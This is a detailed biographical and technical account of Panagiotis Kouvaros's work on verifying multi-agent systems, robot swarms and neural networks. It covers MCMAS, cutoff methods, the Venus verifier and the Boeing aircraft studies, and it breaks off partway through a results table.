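# Panagiotis Kouvaros: a research career from multi-agent verification to neural network verification and Safe Intelligence

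## Education and the field he entered

Panagiotis Kouvaros is a computer scientist who works on the formal verification of AI systems, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property in every case covered. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he earned a first degree at the University of Patras in Greece, then a master's degree and, in 2016, a doctorate at Imperial College London. He held research posts at Imperial from 2018 to 2023 and is now an assistant professor at the University of Limassol in Cyprus. He also works with Safe Intelligence, an Imperial spinout.

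### From Patras to hybrid logic

Kouvaros wrote his first thesis, in bioinformatics, on predicting which proteins interact with one another. He completed it under Spiridon Likothanasis for his 2010 diploma in computer engineering and informatics at Patras. He turned to logic a year later on Imperial's MSc in Advanced Computing, where the logician Ian Hodkinson supervised his thesis, *A Characterisation Theorem for Hybrid Logic with the for-all Binder*. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), he credits Hodkinson with teaching him logic and inspiring him to pursue a doctorate.

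Hybrid logic extends modal logic, a language for describing graphs from the inside. The points of the graph, traditionally called worlds, stand for possible states of affairs, and arrows run from each world to the worlds accessible from it. A modal formula is true or false at a particular world. For example, "possibly p" is true at a world if some arrow leads from there to a world where p is true. But modal logic cannot refer to a specific world, and *A Bisimulation Characterization Theorem for Hybrid Logic with the Current-State Binder* (Hodkinson and Tahiri, 2010) starts from this limitation. Hybrid logic adds names for worlds and "binders" that attach the names. The binder ↓ names the current world, so ↓x◇x is true exactly at the worlds with an arrow to themselves, a condition no modal formula can express. The for-all binder, Kouvaros's subject, ranges over all worlds, so ∀xφ is true if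 φ is true whichever world x names.

A characterisation theorem states exactly what such a logic can express. These theorems are modelled on one that Johan van Benthem proved in the 1970s using bisimulations. A bisimulation is a matching between two graphs in which the same basic facts hold in matched worlds and every arrow on one side has a counterpart on the other. Van Benthem proved that a formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists") has a modal equivalent exactly when it has the same truth value in any two matched worlds. Each hybrid logic needs its own, stricter kind of matching. Hodkinson and Tahiri proved such a theorem for ↓, in the case without constant names for worlds, and Kouvaros proved one for the for-all binder in September 2011. A year later, another of Hodkinson's MSc students studied a third binder in *Hybrid Logic with the Sigma Binder*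 (Dörner, 2012). Dörner also credits Kouvaros with a Lindström theorem for his logic, which identifies a logic by its general properties instead of its grammar.

This is pure logic and not closely related to robots, but Kouvaros used the same objects in his doctoral thesis. The graph in the thesis represents everything a system can do, and he used relations similar to bisimulation to show that a small system and a larger one satisfy the same formulas.

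### Lomuscio's group and MCMAS

Kouvaros stayed at Imperial for his doctorate, now under Alessio Lomuscio. His funding came from a project on trusted autonomous systems supported by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Their first joint papers date from 2013. Lomuscio had also begun in logic, with a 1999 doctorate on the formal logic of knowledge. On his research page, *Towards Verifiable AI*, he describes moving on to automatic checking of multi-agent systems in the 2000s, swarms and other large systems from 2010, and machine learning models from 2015. Kouvaros's career follows the later part of this sequence fairly closely.

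Lomuscio's group, then called Verification of Autonomous Systems, worked mainly on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs or robots interact. One project concerned Autosub6000, an underwater vehicle for deep-ocean exploration. In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle*, Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues used a compiler to translate the engineers' own computer model of the vehicle into a form that a verification tool could handle. They then injected faults automatically to see whether the vehicle could still function. The group is now called the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab, and its open-source software covers neural networks as well as agents.

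The oldest of its well-known tools is MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. A model checker is a program that automatically determines whether a model of a system satisfies a logical formula. Lomuscio and Raimondi presented MCMAS in 2006, when both worked at University College London. Traditional model checkers checked properties about time, such as "the train eventually leaves the tunnel". MCMAS added properties about what agents know and what a group of agents can bring about by acting together. The user describes each agent in a dedicated language, ISPL, by specifying its possible states, its actions, a protocol that fixes which actions it may take in each state, and a rule for its next state. For many kinds of property, if the property fails, MCMAS can produce a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates it.

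### Testing, proof and a robot that knows the door is open

Testing runs a system on individual cases and can miss errors in the cases left out. Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds in every case, even when there are infinitely many. Somebody must first supply a mathematical model of the system and a precise statement of the property, and the proof applies only to that model and that property. In the submarine project, for instance, the check would have missed a fault in the real vehicle that had no counterpart in the converted model.

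Take a robot, a door and the requirement that whenever the door is open, the robot knows it. Temporal-epistemic logic, the logic of time and knowledge in which Kouvaros wrote his doctoral specifications, renders this as

AG(open → K_robot open)

where AG means "always, on every possible run" and K_robot means "the robot knows that". Knowledge here implies nothing about a mind. Each agent has a local state, which contains all the information available to it, and a global state lists the local states of all the agents and of their environment. An agent knows a fact in a given global state if the fact holds in every reachable global state where the agent's own local state is the same.

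Suppose the robot's local state is its sensor reading, "open" or "shut". Since the door is also either open or shut, there are four conceivable global states. If the reading changes at the same instant as the door, the system only reaches the two states in which they agree. The door is then open in every reachable state with the reading "open", so the requirement holds. If the reading instead lags one step behind, opening the door takes the system in one step to a state where the door is open and the reading is still "shut". This step is a counterexample to the requirement, because the robot has the same reading when the door is shut and so does not know that it is open.

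Kouvaros uses a slightly larger example in his thesis. Two trains share a tunnel that has room for one, and a controller operates the lights. Each train is waiting, in the tunnel or away, and the controller is at green or red, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conceivable global states. Only eight can occur if the trains and the controller follow the protocol. Train 1 is in the tunnel in two of these eight, with train 2 waiting in one and away in the other. So when train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is not, but it does not know whether train 2 is waiting or away.

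A basic model-checking algorithm checks whether a system satisfies a formula by starting with the formula's smallest parts. It labels every state with the smallest parts that are true there, then uses those labels to work out where the larger parts are true. A state gets the label "agent i knows φ" if every state that looks the same to agent i already has the label φ. The system passes if all its starting states have the label for the whole formula. The running time grows only in proportion to the length of the formula times the size of the graph, counted as states plus transitions.

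### State explosion

That takes little computation when the graph is small, but the graph grows exponentially with the number of agents because each global state combines one local state from every agent. If each agent has 10 local states, two agents have 100 joint states, six have a million, and n have 10ⁿ, not counting the environment's states. Researchers call this the state explosion problem.

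Much of the research on model checking looks for ways to delay the point at which there are too many states to check. MCMAS encodes sets of states as true-or-false functions rather than listing the states one by one. It stores these functions as ordered binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that merge the repeated parts of a decision tree. For the function "a and (b or c)", the full tree has seven decision points and eight leaves, while the diagram has three decision points and two leaves. In 2015 Kouvaros wrote that MCMAS and its closest rivals could handle around 10¹⁵ states and beyond. By the arithmetic above, fifteen agents with ten states each have 10¹⁵ joint states, and twenty such agents have 100,000 times as many. The limit is approximate because many combinations never occur (ten of the eighteen in the train example) and some systems compress much better than others.

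Compression does not help when the number of agents is not fixed. The designers of a robot swarm may want a guarantee that holds for any number of robots, a need that Imperial College London's *Verification of Swarm Systems* describes for safety-critical uses. A proof for ten robots does not necessarily hold for eleven, because the extra robot may interfere with the others in a new way, and checking each size in turn would never end. Kouvaros studied this problem for his doctorate.

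### Neural networks and local robustness

The model checkers of that period also could only handle agents whose behaviour was written as explicit rules, a restriction that mattered more as the decade went on. In a 2023 overview of his work, *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros counts this as a key limitation because systems such as autonomous vehicles use neural networks for perception and control.

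A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on examples. It consists of layers of nodes, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. In many networks this function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU node is active in the first case and inactive in the second. In a network that classifies images, the inputs are pixel values, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

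Such networks can be accurate on ordinary images and still be fragile. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Testing is a poor defence because even a small image can be slightly altered in far more ways than anyone could try. Verification researchers therefore seek a proof of local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for all inputs within a set distance of a given input. If that distance is ε, measured as the largest change to any single pixel, the proof covers every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. The same idea works for other kinds of change. In a talk summary among Imperial College London's *I-X Research Presentations*, Lomuscio mentions proofs that cover infinitely many changes of lighting. Local robustness is a limited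 property, since it concerns only inputs near the chosen one and can hold even when the network misclassifies that input.

A toy network shows why verification is difficult. It has one input x, two ReLU nodes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output y = a + b. It answers "safe" if y is below 1.5. The problem is to determine whether the network is robust around x = 0, meaning that it answers "safe" for all inputs within a distance of 1.

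A quick method looks at the nodes separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. That range includes values above 1.5, so the method can't determine whether the network is robust. A slower method splits the problem into cases. If x is positive, a = x and b = 0, so y is at most 1; if x is negative, a = 0 and b = −x, so y is again at most 1. The network is therefore robust. If the threshold had been 0.8, the slower method would have found a failure, for example at x = 0.9.

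The quick method is an incomplete verifier, which means it may fail to decide. Its positive answers are still proofs (with a threshold of 2.5, the range from 0 to 2 would have been enough), but the ranges it estimates are wider than the true ones, sometimes too wide to give an answer. The slower method is a complete verifier, which always returns a definite yes or no if given enough time, but it can take too long. Nodes that stay active, or stay inactive, for every input under consideration are stable and need no splitting. Each unstable node can double the number of cases, so 30 of them give up to 2³⁰, more than a billion. As Kouvaros notes, the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method has a running time that stays polynomial in the size of the network.

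Many of the cases are often impossible. The toy network has two unstable nodes and so four combinations in principle, but a and b are never active together. Kouvaros later built a verification method on implications of this kind between nodes. Incomplete methods scale better than complete ones and can also help them, because the limits they compute on each node's values can tighten the exact problem that a complete verifier solves.

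## Doctoral and early postdoctoral work: proofs for any number of agents, 2011–2018

In his doctoral thesis, submitted in October 2015, Kouvaros studied systems whose designers do not know how many agents will take part. His main example is robot swarms, but he also mentions auctions, voting protocols and supply chains. Checking every possible number of agents in turn would never end, so he looked for cases in which a finite number of checks determines the result for all of them.

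### One template, any number of copies

He starts with a finite description of infinitely many systems, which he calls a parameterised interpreted system. It consists of an agent template and an environment, and its parameter is the number of agents, n. The template describes an agent's behaviour, much as an MCMAS user would describe a single agent. The environment contains what the agents share, such as a traffic light. Setting n = 5 produces five copies of the template and one environment, an ordinary multi-agent system that a model checker can check.

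A property that covers all sizes cannot name particular agents, so it uses variables. For trains that share a tunnel, one such property is

∀u,v AG(tunnel_u → K_u ¬tunnel_v)

which means that whenever a train u is in the tunnel, it knows that no other train v is there. The formula makes a claim about every pair of trains, but all the trains follow the same template, so it is enough to check one pair.

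The verification problem is to decide whether such a formula is true for every n. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that the problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can give a correct answer for every system and every property. A method must therefore either fail to answer in some cases or apply only to a restricted class of systems. Kouvaros developed methods of both kinds, based on cutoffs. A cutoff is a number of agents c such that if the property is true in every system with up to c agents, it is also true in every larger system.

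### Why two trains are enough

The tunnel shows how a cutoff argument works. The thesis has a version with two kinds of train, but one kind is enough here. Each train waits, enters when the light is green, leaves, and later comes back to wait. A train turns the light red when it enters and green when it leaves.

Deleting every move by trains 3 to 100 from a run with 100 trains leaves a possible run with two trains, provided the light still has the right colour at each remaining move. It does, because when one of trains 3 to 100 enters the tunnel, the light turns red and no other train can enter until that train leaves, which turns the light green again. So whenever train 1 or train 2 uses the light, the light has the colour it would have had without the other trains. Conversely, any run with two trains is also a run with 100 trains in which the other 98 wait for ever.

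Trains 1 and 2 can therefore go through the same combinations of states in both systems, apart from pauses while other trains move. Kouvaros leaves the operator "at the next step" out of the logic for systems like this one, so the pauses can't affect whether a formula is true. What train 1 knows about train 2 depends only on which combinations can occur, so it is also the same in both systems. This makes two a cutoff. The earlier example showed that the property holds with two trains, so it holds for any number of them.

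In the thesis, some trains have priority, and the controller switches between serving the two kinds. All the trains have to take part in the switch together, so each extra train copies the moves of train 1, rather than waiting, until it is in a position to join in. The cutoff is two trains of each kind.

### How the agents communicate

How the agents interact determines whether a cutoff exists and how hard it is to compute. In a synchronous system, all agents act at every tick of a common clock. In Kouvaros's version, each agent can observe which actions the others have just performed, but not which agents, or how many, performed them. He showed that these systems always have a cutoff and gave a procedure for computing it.

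The procedure starts from a simplified model that records which local states have at least one agent in them, but not how many. This one model represents systems of all sizes, so a property that holds in it holds for every swarm. But it also contains runs that no real swarm could perform. For example, because the model records only that the nest is occupied, one robot can leave the nest at every step forever.

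A real swarm can repeat such a cycle only a limited number of times, and the limit depends on its size. Kouvaros's key observation is that a formula with d nested temporal operators has the same truth value for any number of repetitions greater than d. The procedure therefore keeps only the runs that repeat a cycle at most d + 1 times, and looks for a number of agents large enough to perform all of them, which is then a cutoff.

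He applies this to robots that move in step along a track and should stop between positions 2 and 4. Each robot has a sensor that may be wrong by one position, and the robot halts when the reading is 3 or more, so every robot halts by position 4. Kouvaros calculates that four robots are enough to cover everything that can happen at each of four steps. The property also refers to two robots, so the cutoff is 4 × 4 + 2 = 18.

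The results vary more for asynchronous agents, which act at their own pace. If they interact only by broadcast, meaning actions that all of them perform together, there is again a method that always gives a correct answer. In the thesis's version, the cutoff is the number of agents that the formula mentions, so a single check is enough. Broadcast-only interaction is restrictive, however, because it doesn't let an agent interact with the environment on its own, as a train does when it enters the tunnel.

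In his 2023 overview, Kouvaros gives two conditions for agents that also interact with the environment one at a time. First, in a system with only one agent, the environment must never block an interaction that the agent is ready for. Second, each interaction must be possible in only one state of the environment. The trains meet both conditions, because a lone train always finds the light green when it is ready to enter, and trains can enter only on green and leave only on red. In 2013 he and Lomuscio published a procedure that, under these conditions, computes cutoffs in time proportional to the size of the agent template. Two years later they dropped the second condition, but the new procedure takes exponential time. The thesis also contains a more general asynchronous procedure that may search for a cutoff forever.

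Some systems have no cutoff, meaning no single number of agents is enough to check a whole class of properties. For any one property a sufficient number always exists, because if the property fails at some size, that size will do, and if it never fails, any number will. The difficulty is finding it. Suppose each robot in a swarm can open a gate once before its battery runs out, so that n robots can open it at most n times. Refuting the claim that the gate opens at most five times takes six robots, and refuting the same claim about a hundred takes 101, so no single number is enough for every such claim.

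Kouvaros similarly says that systems without cutoffs often involve cycles, and that how many times these can repeat depends on the exact number of agents. He considers such behaviour impractical and cites evidence from other researchers that real systems tend to have cutoffs. This is a judgement about the protocols engineers build, not a theorem, and a swarm with limited batteries or single-use parts might be an exception.

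### MCMAS-P and the swarm experiments

Kouvaros implemented the asynchronous procedures in MCMAS-P, an extension of MCMAS. The user supplies the templates and the formulas. The program identifies the kinds of communication involved, selects a procedure, computes a cutoff and calls MCMAS to check the systems up to that size. Kouvaros ran it on a computer with a 3.4 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory, with these results:

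| System | Cutoff | Reachable states | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and tunnel | 2 priority and 2 ordinary trains | 64 | 0 s |
| Robot foraging | 2 robots and 3 food sources | 648 | 0 s |
| Alpha swarm algorithm | 3 robots | 177,243 | 532 s |
| Three cache protocols | not needed | 108 to 216 | 1 to 6 s |

The cache protocols keep copies of the same data consistent across processors. Verifying them required no cutoff because the property was true in the simplified model that represents systems of every size.

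For comparison, he ran ordinary MCMAS on the train problem with fixed numbers of trains. Forty trains took 128 seconds and sixty took 1,317. With eighty, MCMAS had not finished after an hour. The cutoff method examines only four trains, and its result holds for any number.

In the foraging example, robots leave a nest, wander until they see food, move towards it and bring it back. The property to check is that whenever a food source has been found, every robot knows it. The method starts with the one robot and one food source that the property mentions, then adds an agent for each state on which another agent's action depends. A food source can only become "found" if a robot is moving towards it, which adds one robot. The robots' actions depend on both states of a food source, "found" and "not found", which adds two food sources. MCMAS-P then checks six combinations, from one robot and one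 food source up to two robots and three food sources.

Kouvaros reports in the thesis that the property holds. It would fail for the robots as drawn there, because a robot moving towards food is in the same local state just before and just after it reaches the food. The drawn robots and food sources also allow at most 4² × 2³ = 128 states at the cutoff, but the table lists 648, which suggests that he tested a more detailed encoding. The calculation of the cutoff does not depend on this difference.

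The Alpha algorithm is meant to keep a swarm of robots together. A robot moves forward while it has enough neighbours within wireless range. When it has too few, it turns round, and once it has enough again, it makes a random 90-degree turn. Clare Dixon and colleagues had found in 2012 that three robots can lose touch. Two set off east together and the third goes west. The third turns round when it loses contact, but all three are then travelling east at the same speed, so it never catches up.

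No number of simulations could rule out that a larger swarm would behave differently. Kouvaros considered a five-by-five grid whose edges wrap around, and the property that each robot knows it will be connected infinitely often. He showed that three robots are a cutoff, meaning that any larger swarm has the property exactly when a swarm of three does. The property failed with three robots, so it fails for every larger swarm. Finding the cutoff took 507 of the 532 seconds.

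He also analysed a more elaborate algorithm, Beta, in which a robot that loses sight of another considers how many of its neighbours can still see the lost robot. He calculated a cutoff of 16 and concluded that the robots do not settle into one permanent cluster. He worked this out on paper because MCMAS-P did not handle synchronous systems. In his 2023 overview, Kouvaros writes that this line of work made it possible for the first time to verify aggregation and foraging algorithms for any number of robots. However, the swarm models are very simple, with a small grid and robots that always follow the rules.

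Kouvaros and Lomuscio published the asynchronous results in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2016, under nearly the same title as the thesis. According to his curriculum vitae, the article was among the journal's three most downloaded papers that year. Imperial submitted it to the UK's 2021 assessment of university research and stated that it had contributed to a £1.3 million fellowship for Lomuscio.

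### Faulty robots

A swarm may contain many cheap robots, some of which will probably break. In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore add a second template for agents that can do everything the normal ones do but can also go wrong. A true-or-false value in such an agent's state may flip, change at random or get stuck, and a number may drift up or down or get stuck. The problem is to determine whether a property holds in systems of every size, as long as the proportion of faulty agents stays within a given limit.

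The strictest requirement is that the property stays true whatever the faulty agents do, so that a flying formation, for example, would never break up. A weaker requirement, recoverability, allows a fault to break the property as long as the property eventually becomes true again, so the formation could break up but would always re-form. Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that their method always gives a correct answer for the class of systems they studied, and used it to find the proportion of faults below which the Alpha algorithm still meets its specifications.

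This method tests one limit at a time, so finding the highest tolerable proportion means repeating a computationally demanding check. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), calculate the proportion in a single pass. They adapt the basic model-checking algorithm, which labels each state with the formulas that are true there. Their version searches for ways the property can fail, and adds to each label the smallest proportion of faulty agents that makes the failure possible. When a failure depends on two conditions, the label records the larger of their proportions if both are required and the smaller if either is enough. The label on the starting state gives the answer.

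Suppose a swarm of ten robots can lose its formation in two ways, one that requires three faulty robots and one that requires five. The starting state gets the label 0.3. The swarm keeps its formation if fewer than 30 per cent of its robots are faulty, but may lose it at 30 per cent.

The labels apply to a swarm of fixed size. To cover all sizes in a discrete version of the problem, Kouvaros and colleagues combined the algorithm with a cutoff. They tested the combined method on swarm protocols for transport and aggregation.

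### Open systems, security protocols and posts

A proof for every fixed number of agents does not cover a system that agents can join or leave while it runs. Kouvaros had pointed this out in his thesis, using the example of a train that disappears from the system while it is in the tunnel. The light then stays red and no train can ever enter again. Kouvaros, Lomuscio, Edoardo Pirovano and Hashan Punchihewa addressed such "open" systems in a 2019 paper, which Imperial College London lists among the publications of its swarm project. They solved the problem by translating open systems into parameterised interpreted systems, so that the existing methods applied.

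In 2016, Kouvaros and Lomuscio showed with Ioana Boureanu that a similar translation works for security protocols, where the unknown number is how many sessions run at the same time. They assumed the standard Dolev-Yao attacker, who can intercept and forge messages but cannot break the encryption. In 2017, Kouvaros and Lomuscio worked with Francesco Belardinelli on agents that handle data with infinitely many possible values. They first replaced the infinite data with a finite abstraction and then dealt with the number of agents as before. Other papers from 2016 concern how swarms reach agreement and what groups of agents can achieve by acting together.

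Kouvaros did much of this work while moving between universities. He received his doctorate in June 2016, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council awarded him a Doctoral Prize Fellowship the same year. According to his curriculum vitae, he also gave invited talks in Évry and Wrocław that year. In 2017 he taught two courses at the University of Cyprus, one on data structures and algorithms and one on computer science and information systems.

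The 2017 paper on fault tolerance lists his affiliations as Imperial and the University of Naples Federico II. His CV does not mention Naples, but it lists only his most recent posts. The 2018 paper lists him in the computer science department of the University of Cyprus. He returned to Imperial as a research associate that same year.

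## The move to neural networks at Imperial, 2018–2023

According to his curriculum vitae, Kouvaros worked at Imperial on Assured Autonomy, first as a research associate and from 2022 as a research fellow. This programme of the US defence research agency DARPA concerned autonomous systems with components trained on data rather than programmed by hand.

In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018), Kouvaros and Lomuscio explain that they took up neural network verification because no existing method could give formal guarantees about how an autonomous vehicle recognises objects. Such vehicles typically combine a neural network for recognition with a conventional control system, which could already be verified. Since the control system acts on the network's output, a proof about the control system alone does little to show that the vehicle is safe.

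The mathematical problem also changed. In his doctoral work, Kouvaros used cutoffs to reduce infinitely many systems to a few. A trained network is a single fixed system, but it has infinitely many possible inputs.

### Shifted, scaled and brightened images

Most verifiers at the time checked local robustness to small changes in individual pixels. Kouvaros and Lomuscio argued that this leaves out much of the variation in real camera images, such as an object appearing further to the left or in brighter light. These changes can alter many pixels by a large amount even though a person still sees the same object.

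Their example uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. A brightened copy of one digit is at a distance of 17.16 from the original, measured as the largest change to any pixel, and a copy with random noise is at 16.02. So a robustness guarantee based on distance can't cover the brightened copy without also covering the noisy one, although it is much less clear that the noisy one should be classified as the same digit.

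They therefore defined robustness in terms of the transformation itself. Let T be a transformation with adjustable settings d, and let D be the range of settings to check. A network N is "locally transformationally robust" for an image x if

N(T_d(x)) = N(x) for every d in D

For a shift, d is the number of pixels the image moves in each direction. For lighting, d is a pair of numbers (μ, ν) that turns each pixel value p into μp + ν, so μ changes the contrast and ν changes the brightness.

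To check the property, they treated the transformation as extra layers in front of the network and wrote both as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A final constraint requires some wrong class to score at least as high as the right one. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the network is robust. To allow for shifts by a fraction of a pixel, they also let every pixel vary slightly. This strengthens the proofs, but it means some reported failures may be images that no real shift would produce.

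They tested a network of 1,481 nodes that was 93 per cent accurate on MNIST, using 100 images that it classified correctly. The network was very fragile. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, their tool gave a result for 63 images within the time limit, and none were robust. For the smallest lighting changes, it gave a result for all 100, and two were robust.

Some of the reported counts are inconsistent. When the images shrank by a factor of 2 to 3, the tool reached a result for 97 images and found none robust. So at most three could be robust over the wider range of 2 to 9, but the paper reports seven. Perhaps the tests used different images, but very few passed in either case.

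Kouvaros and Lomuscio also added more than 10,000 transformed images from the tool to a network's training data. The network's accuracy on transformed digits rose from 19 to only 26 per cent.

### How Venus encodes a network

They called the tool Venus. In 2020, Botoeva, Kouvaros, Jan Kronqvist, Lomuscio and Ruth Misener presented a much faster version that avoided much of the search, in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*. All five worked in Imperial's computing department.

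Venus translates each ReLU node into linear constraints. Let z be the weighted sum that enters the node and x = max(0, z) its output. Venus first calculates limits l and u such that z always lies between them. A stable node needs only one constraint, which is x = z if l is at least 0 and x = 0 if u is at most 0. An unstable node needs an extra variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

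x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ uδ, x ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the last constraint becomes x ≤ z, which together with x ≥ z gives x = z. When δ = 0, the constraint x ≤ uδ becomes x ≤ 0, which together with x ≥ 0 gives x = 0. So δ indicates whether the node is active.

Venus passes the constraints to Gurobi, a commercial solver that uses branch and bound. The solver first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but allows false solutions. For example, if l = −1, u = 1 and z = 0, the solver can choose δ = 0.5 and x = 0.5, although the true output is 0. If this loosened problem has no solution, the network is robust. Otherwise the solver picks a node, tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately, and repeats the process in each branch. Tighter limits l and u rule out more false solutions.

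### Dependencies between nodes

In the toy network described earlier, whenever one node is active, the other is inactive. Botoeva and colleagues call such an implication between the states of two nodes a dependency, and Venus finds dependencies automatically.

Their example has two layers. Call two of the nodes in the first layer p and q, and a node in the second layer r. The output of p lies between 0 and 2, and that of q between 0 and 1. The input to r is p − q, which lies between −1 and 2, so r is unstable. But if q is inactive, its output is 0 and the input to r is just p, which is never negative. An inactive q therefore forces r to be active. (The caption to the paper's diagram says "inactive", but the calculation in the text gives "active".)

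This dependency rules out one of the four combinations of states for q and r, the one in which both are inactive. If the network has n unstable nodes, the other n − 2 have 2ⁿ⁻² combinations of states, so the dependency removes 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ configurations, or a quarter. A second dependency, between two other nodes, removes a quarter of the remaining configurations.

Venus gives the solver this information as a cut, an extra constraint that excludes useless parts of the search, in this case δ_q + δ_r ≥ 1. Venus calculates cuts while the solver is running, because each node the solver fixes narrows the limits on other nodes, which often reveals more dependencies. Some of these dependencies hold only in the current branch, so the full formula for a cut includes extra terms that ensure it has no effect in other branches.

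Looking for dependencies takes time, and too many cuts slow the solver down. On MNIST, Venus did best when it ran the analysis at about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities.

Venus can also split the problem by halving the range of one input at a time, choosing the input whose halving makes the most nodes stable. This works well for a network with five inputs but doesn't help much with a digit image, which has 784 pixels, because halving the range of one pixel changes very little.

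### Tests against other verifiers

Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with three other complete verifiers: Marabou and Neurify, the leading ones at the time, and NSVerify, an earlier MILP-based tool. One set of problems used ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to steer to avoid collisions. The others concerned the local robustness of one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Each problem had a time limit of one hour.

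| Verifier | ACAS Xu: solved of 172 | MNIST: solved of 100 | CIFAR-10: solved of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 170 (19,643 s) | 100 (5,953 s) | 100 (857 s) |
| Neurify | 167 (23,629 s) | 65 (126,007 s) | 76 (87,178 s) |
| Marabou | 156 (140,917 s) | 0 (86,400 s) | 0 (86,400 s) |
| NSVerify | 6 (86,400 s) | 95 (26,907 s) | 100 (6,899 s) |

Venus solved the most problems on ACAS Xu and MNIST and tied with NSVerify on CIFAR-10, but the total times overstate its speed on easy problems. Neurify ran out of memory on 35 of the MNIST problems, and each counted as a full hour. On the MNIST problems that Venus, Neurify and NSVerify all solved, Neurify took 7 seconds in total and Venus took 573. Neurify was also quicker at finding counterexamples. Venus's main strength was finishing the hard cases.

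Dependency analysis explains only part of Venus's success. The researchers switched it off for ACAS Xu, so the result there came from splitting the inputs. On MNIST, the basic encoding alone solved 98 of 100 problems in 13,555 seconds. Adding dependencies reduced the time to 9,729 seconds. Adding a different kind of cut, which other researchers had published in 2019, reduced it to 6,778 seconds and solved all 100. The full combination was the fastest.

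### Choosing which node to split

In the 2020 version, the solver chose which node to split next without using any information specific to neural networks. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) introduced a new version, Venus2, which makes this choice itself. Venus2 builds a graph with two points for every unstable node, one for "active" and one for "inactive", and an arrow for every dependency. Following the arrows from a node's two points shows how many other nodes it would fix. Venus2 splits the node that fixes the most, and each node fixed needs one fewer whole-number variable. If the arrows from one state lead to a contradiction, Venus2 discards that branch immediately.

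The test set contained 336 problems from the first international competition for neural network verifiers, held in 2020. Of these, 186 concerned ACAS Xu and 150 three MNIST networks with two, four and six layers. Venus2 solved all 336 within the limit of 30 minutes per problem. The runner-up, nnenum, solved 293.

The paper reports a performance gain of 145 per cent, which is how much longer nnenum took than Venus2 on average (237.0 seconds against 96.6). Unsolved problems counted as 30 minutes, so the gain comes largely from the hardest ones. On the six-layer network with the larger perturbation, Venus2 solved all 25 problems and nnenum solved six. When Kouvaros and Lomuscio replaced their rule with random choices, Venus2 solved only 18 of those 25, which is good evidence that the rule matters. On ACAS Xu, nnenum was faster, averaging 1.8 seconds against Venus2's 11.3.

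In 2021 Kouvaros also worked on incomplete verifiers, which replace each ReLU with looser constraints that are easier to handle. He and his colleagues used dependencies within a layer to choose tighter constraints. According to Kouvaros, this made it possible to prove that vision networks were robust where earlier methods had been inconclusive.

### The Boeing studies

Boeing also took part in Assured Autonomy and supplied networks from its own prototypes. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues examined two of these networks in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021). Francesco Leofante at Imperial and Dragos Margineantu at Boeing were co-authors and also worked on the later study.

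The first network classifies obstacles in images taken from an approaching aircraft. Boeing trained it on vehicles and people, and it is meant to report anything else as a novel object. It has roughly 100,000 nodes and takes colour images of 255 × 255 pixels, which the existing version of Venus could not handle. The researchers rewrote the encoding to exploit the fact that each node in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the previous layer.

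They checked local robustness on 20 images, with a two-hour limit for each. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.0001, Venus proved all 20 robust. At 0.001, it proved six robust, found counterexamples for two and ran out of time on 12. At 0.01, it proved none robust and found counterexamples for ten, including a vehicle that the network classified as a novel object.

These proofs cover very small changes. One brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, so even the 0.001 test allows a change of less than one step. The counterexamples at 0.01 are more informative about how the network might behave in practice.

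The other network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. It estimates the probability of a collision from the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle. If the probability exceeds 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing and tries again. The network has only eight inputs and two hidden layers of 128 nodes, and Venus completed every check in less than a second. In all 50 safe situations, the estimate stayed below the threshold under every perturbation tested. In the 50 collision situations, the network was robust to the smallest perturbation in 48 and to the largest in 45.

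The researchers then varied one input at a time and found that the other vehicle's speed caused the most failures, three out of 50. They point out that some of these may not be errors, because a slower vehicle might avoid the collision. Local robustness assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout the region checked, which is doubtful here.

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) applied verification to a much larger network. The network finds 16 points on a runway, such as the corners and the touchdown markings, in an image from a landing aircraft. A separate algorithm then uses these points to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The network has 75 layers and about two million trainable parameters, and supporting its structure required a complete overhaul of Venus.

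The property was that all 16 points stay at exactly the same pixels when the image changes. The researchers used 20 images and a limit of three hours:

| Change to the image | Size of change | Robust | Not robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
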